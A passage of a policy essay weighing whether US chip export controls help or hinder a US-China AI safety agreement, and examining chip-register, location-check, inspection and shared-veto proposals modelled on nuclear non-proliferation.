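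Beijing's actions are better evidence than its complaints of whether the controls made an agreement harder. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, so it is willing to stop safety talks over a grievance. It did not stop talks over chips in November 2026. Xi met Trump two days after the protests, and it was Xi who asked for cooperation on safety.

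Chinese commentators have also been fairly positive about the talks. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to the Associated Press. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the May summit with a "more pragmatic" approach to AI, but adds that competition in advanced technologies "continues to intensify".

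The controls may even have made Beijing more interested in an agreement, because a country that is behind gains from limits on the leader, and a chip shortage makes it harder to catch up any other way. The leader has less reason to accept limits. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the controls made China more willing to agree and America less willing, they did not make an agreement much more likely.

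Putting AI safety into the trade talks has a similar drawback, because a dispute over tariffs or soybeans could interrupt the AI dialogue too, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. But the talks now include the officials who could exchange access to chips for safety commitments, which the Geneva talks did not.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Some researchers see the controls as the beginning of an international system like the one for nuclear material. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Its model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect how they use it. Under Belfield's plan, a new International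 AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and only countries that met them could import large numbers of advanced chips.

Belfield would start with a register of advanced chips, which could work at first with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check the register at random and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any missing chip. Later chips would have built-in security features. Members would make access to chips depend on the agency's standards only after these steps.

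The United States currently blocks China from getting the best chips, whatever safety rules China adopts. Belfield argues that the agreement would treat China better because it would offer "a path for loosening this restriction". Even so, Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and leave China out, partly because China objects to the chip controls. By this account, the system is built on the controls, but they also make China, its most important potential member, less likely to join.

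Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, use the comparison differently. In the "compute security" part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states. Sellers would need licences naming the chips and the recipient, and officials would verify that obsolete chips had been put out of use.

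China could be a partner in securing AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, because neither country wanted anyone else to get it. They suggest that strict American protection of chips might encourage China to protect its own. The existing controls send China a different message, because their aim is to keep it from getting the chips.

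### Where the uranium comparison fails

Like enriched uranium, advanced AI chips are expensive, hard to make and possible to count. Belfield argues that their supply is easier to control, because many steps in making them have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods covered by the main nuclear export group has between six and 59 manufacturers. Advanced AI chips also make up only roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

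But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one. The number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls every year. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, about 32,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by six times a year, as Epoch AI estimates, developers could reach the same capability after three years with

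32,000 ÷ 6³ ≈ 150 H100s

A treaty that fixed the number of chips would soon miss models as capable as the ones it was written to catch.

Unlike someone who steals uranium, a thief who steals a model's weights can also make any number of copies, and can run them on far fewer chips than the developer used for training. Chip controls therefore need good computer security to go with them, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues give equal attention to protecting weights.

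Inspectors can usually tell peaceful uranium from weapons uranium by its enrichment, because most reactor fuel is enriched to below 5% and weapons need about 90%. Chips used for peaceful and dangerous purposes have no such physical difference, so an inspector has to find out what a chip has been used for.

When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both had nuclear weapons and mainly wanted to stop other countries from getting them. Neither depended on the other for uranium. An AI treaty would have to restrain the two leading powers, the United States and China, while the United States controlled much of China's supply of advanced chips.

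### What a treaty would need from chips

| Requirement | How it could work | What existed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A register | Makers and owners report every transfer | Company sales records and licence files, with no shared register |
| Location checks | Chips answer timed signals | Nvidia software; the Chip Security Act was still before Congress |
| Records of large training runs | Developers declare runs and chips keep logs | EU duties on models above 10^25 operations; no exchange of records between the US and China |
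| Inspection | Officials visit sites, helped by cameras and satellites | BIS visits to some foreign buyers and government tests of finished models |
| A way to stop a forbidden run | Chips need regular approval codes | Research proposals |

Location checks are probably the easiest part. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a chip registered in Johor, Malaysia, is still there. A computer in nearby Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in two milliseconds, the chip can't be in China.

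A late reply is weaker evidence, because a busy network also causes delays. Belfield writes that a chip moved from Europe to China would reply a few microseconds late, but the delay over that distance would be tens of milliseconds, which is much easier to measure. The bigger weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it on a machine in Johor to reply in the chip's place while the chip worked elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such features will not be perfect and would use them alongside ordinary export controls.

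Location checks have already caused distrust. Beijing summoned Nvidia in 2025 over fears that its chips had tracking functions. A treaty might reduce this distrust by letting engineers from both countries examine the design. Chinese companies' chips, which supply about half the computing power inside China, would be harder to include because Washington can't tell Huawei what to build into them.

Records of training runs would let inspectors work with small samples. If a fraction *f* of a country's chips take part in a hidden run, and inspectors read the logs of *n* chips chosen at random, their chance of picking at least one of those chips is

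1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

ChinaTalk's analyst estimated the computing power inside China at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If these were all identical H100s, a hidden training run on 32,000 of them would use 1.8% of the total, and inspectors would need to sample only about 170 chips for a 95% chance of finding one involved. A biological model trained with 10^23 operations would need only about 32 H100s for three months, so inspectors would have to sample about 170,000 chips for the same chance. Sampling could therefore catch very large training runs, but not the small specialised models that might help someone design a pathogen.

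The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and that the logs have not been falsified. Smuggling has made the first assumption much less realistic. The same analyst's central estimate for smuggled chips is 452,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 14 simultaneous hidden runs of 10^26 operations each. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought most of those chips openly, and Nvidia's sales records would show who had them. In this respect the controls have made a later treaty harder to verify.

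Inspectors would therefore also have to look for undeclared data centres. A site with 32,000 H100s would need about 45 megawatts, as much as a large factory. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find such sites. That seems right for the biggest ones, but 32 H100s would fit in an ordinary office building.

Neither government wants the other's officials to read its laboratories' code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system inspect the code on site and report only whether the laboratory had followed the rules. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust that the system was unbiased and would not leak secrets, and after the break-ins of 2026 they might demand strong evidence of both.

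The most ambitious chip features would let governments stop an AI training run. Belfield describes chips that slow down or shut off without regular approval codes, and others that start a large run only if several parties approve. If the US government alone held the codes, no Chinese government would accept such chips for important work. A shared veto would be fairer, but it would let the Chinese government stop American training runs, which the US government has shown no sign of accepting.

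### Does the lever wear out?

The main objection to using chips as leverage is that China is learning to do without American ones. Withholding chips to gain an advantage now may leave the United States unable to use them to enforce an agreement later.

Offering China Nvidia chips would give the US less leverage if Huawei's output grew faster than Nvidia's. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would give China about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 880,000 that year. Those Nvidia chips would raise China's supply to about 3.6 times what Huawei alone could provide. If Huawei made five times as much, the same Nvidia chips would increase the supply by only about half. Nvidia's chips will also improve, however, so the leverage weakens only if Huawei gains on Nvidia, which it had not clearly done by the end of 2026.

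The controls also change how Washington can bargain with Beijing. Washington can threaten to cut off a country that depends on its chips, but once it has done so, it can only offer to resume sales. Such an offer works only if Beijing believes that the chips will keep coming, and repeated changes to the H20 and H200 rules gave it little reason to believe that. Selling more chips would preserve the threat but help Chinese developers in the meantime.

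This objection is right about the direction but probably exaggerates the controls' role. China was trying to replace American chips before 2022, and in 2026 its officials turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. Looser rules might have slowed the loss of leverage without stopping it. Belfield also points out that rivals would have to copy a supply chain that took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

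A better reply is that the controls may still provide leverage for some years after Chinese chip designs have caught up. A Chinese company can design a good AI processor much sooner than China can make all the machines and memory needed to produce millions of them. ASML still has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and three companies still make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Chinese factories also depend on foreign suppliers for parts and repairs to older machines.

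It would still not last forever. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people involved thought 2030 was more realistic. Cutting off tools also works slowly, because it limits the chips a country can make in future but leaves existing data centres running.

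American developers need these suppliers too, which is another advantage for a treaty. The Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan could in principle withhold machines, memory or chips from whichever power broke the rules. If only Washington could enforce an agreement, Beijing would have no protection against American cheating. But all four countries depend on the United States for their security, and the foreign direct product rule already gives Washington a say over what their companies sell, so China would have little reason to regard them as neutral.

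Hendrycks and colleagues describe a source of leverage that does not depend on trade. Each power can threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, and both might accept inspections to avoid sabotage. This leverage would remain if China became self-sufficient in chips, but a mistaken or excessive attack could start the kind of war that an agreement is meant to prevent.

Time is the main difficulty for all these plans. Eleven years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Belfield expects the institutions for AI to take years or decades. If the talks that began in Geneva in 2024 took as long as the nuclear treaty did, they would produce a treaty in 2035, several years after China hopes to be making advanced chips on its own machines.
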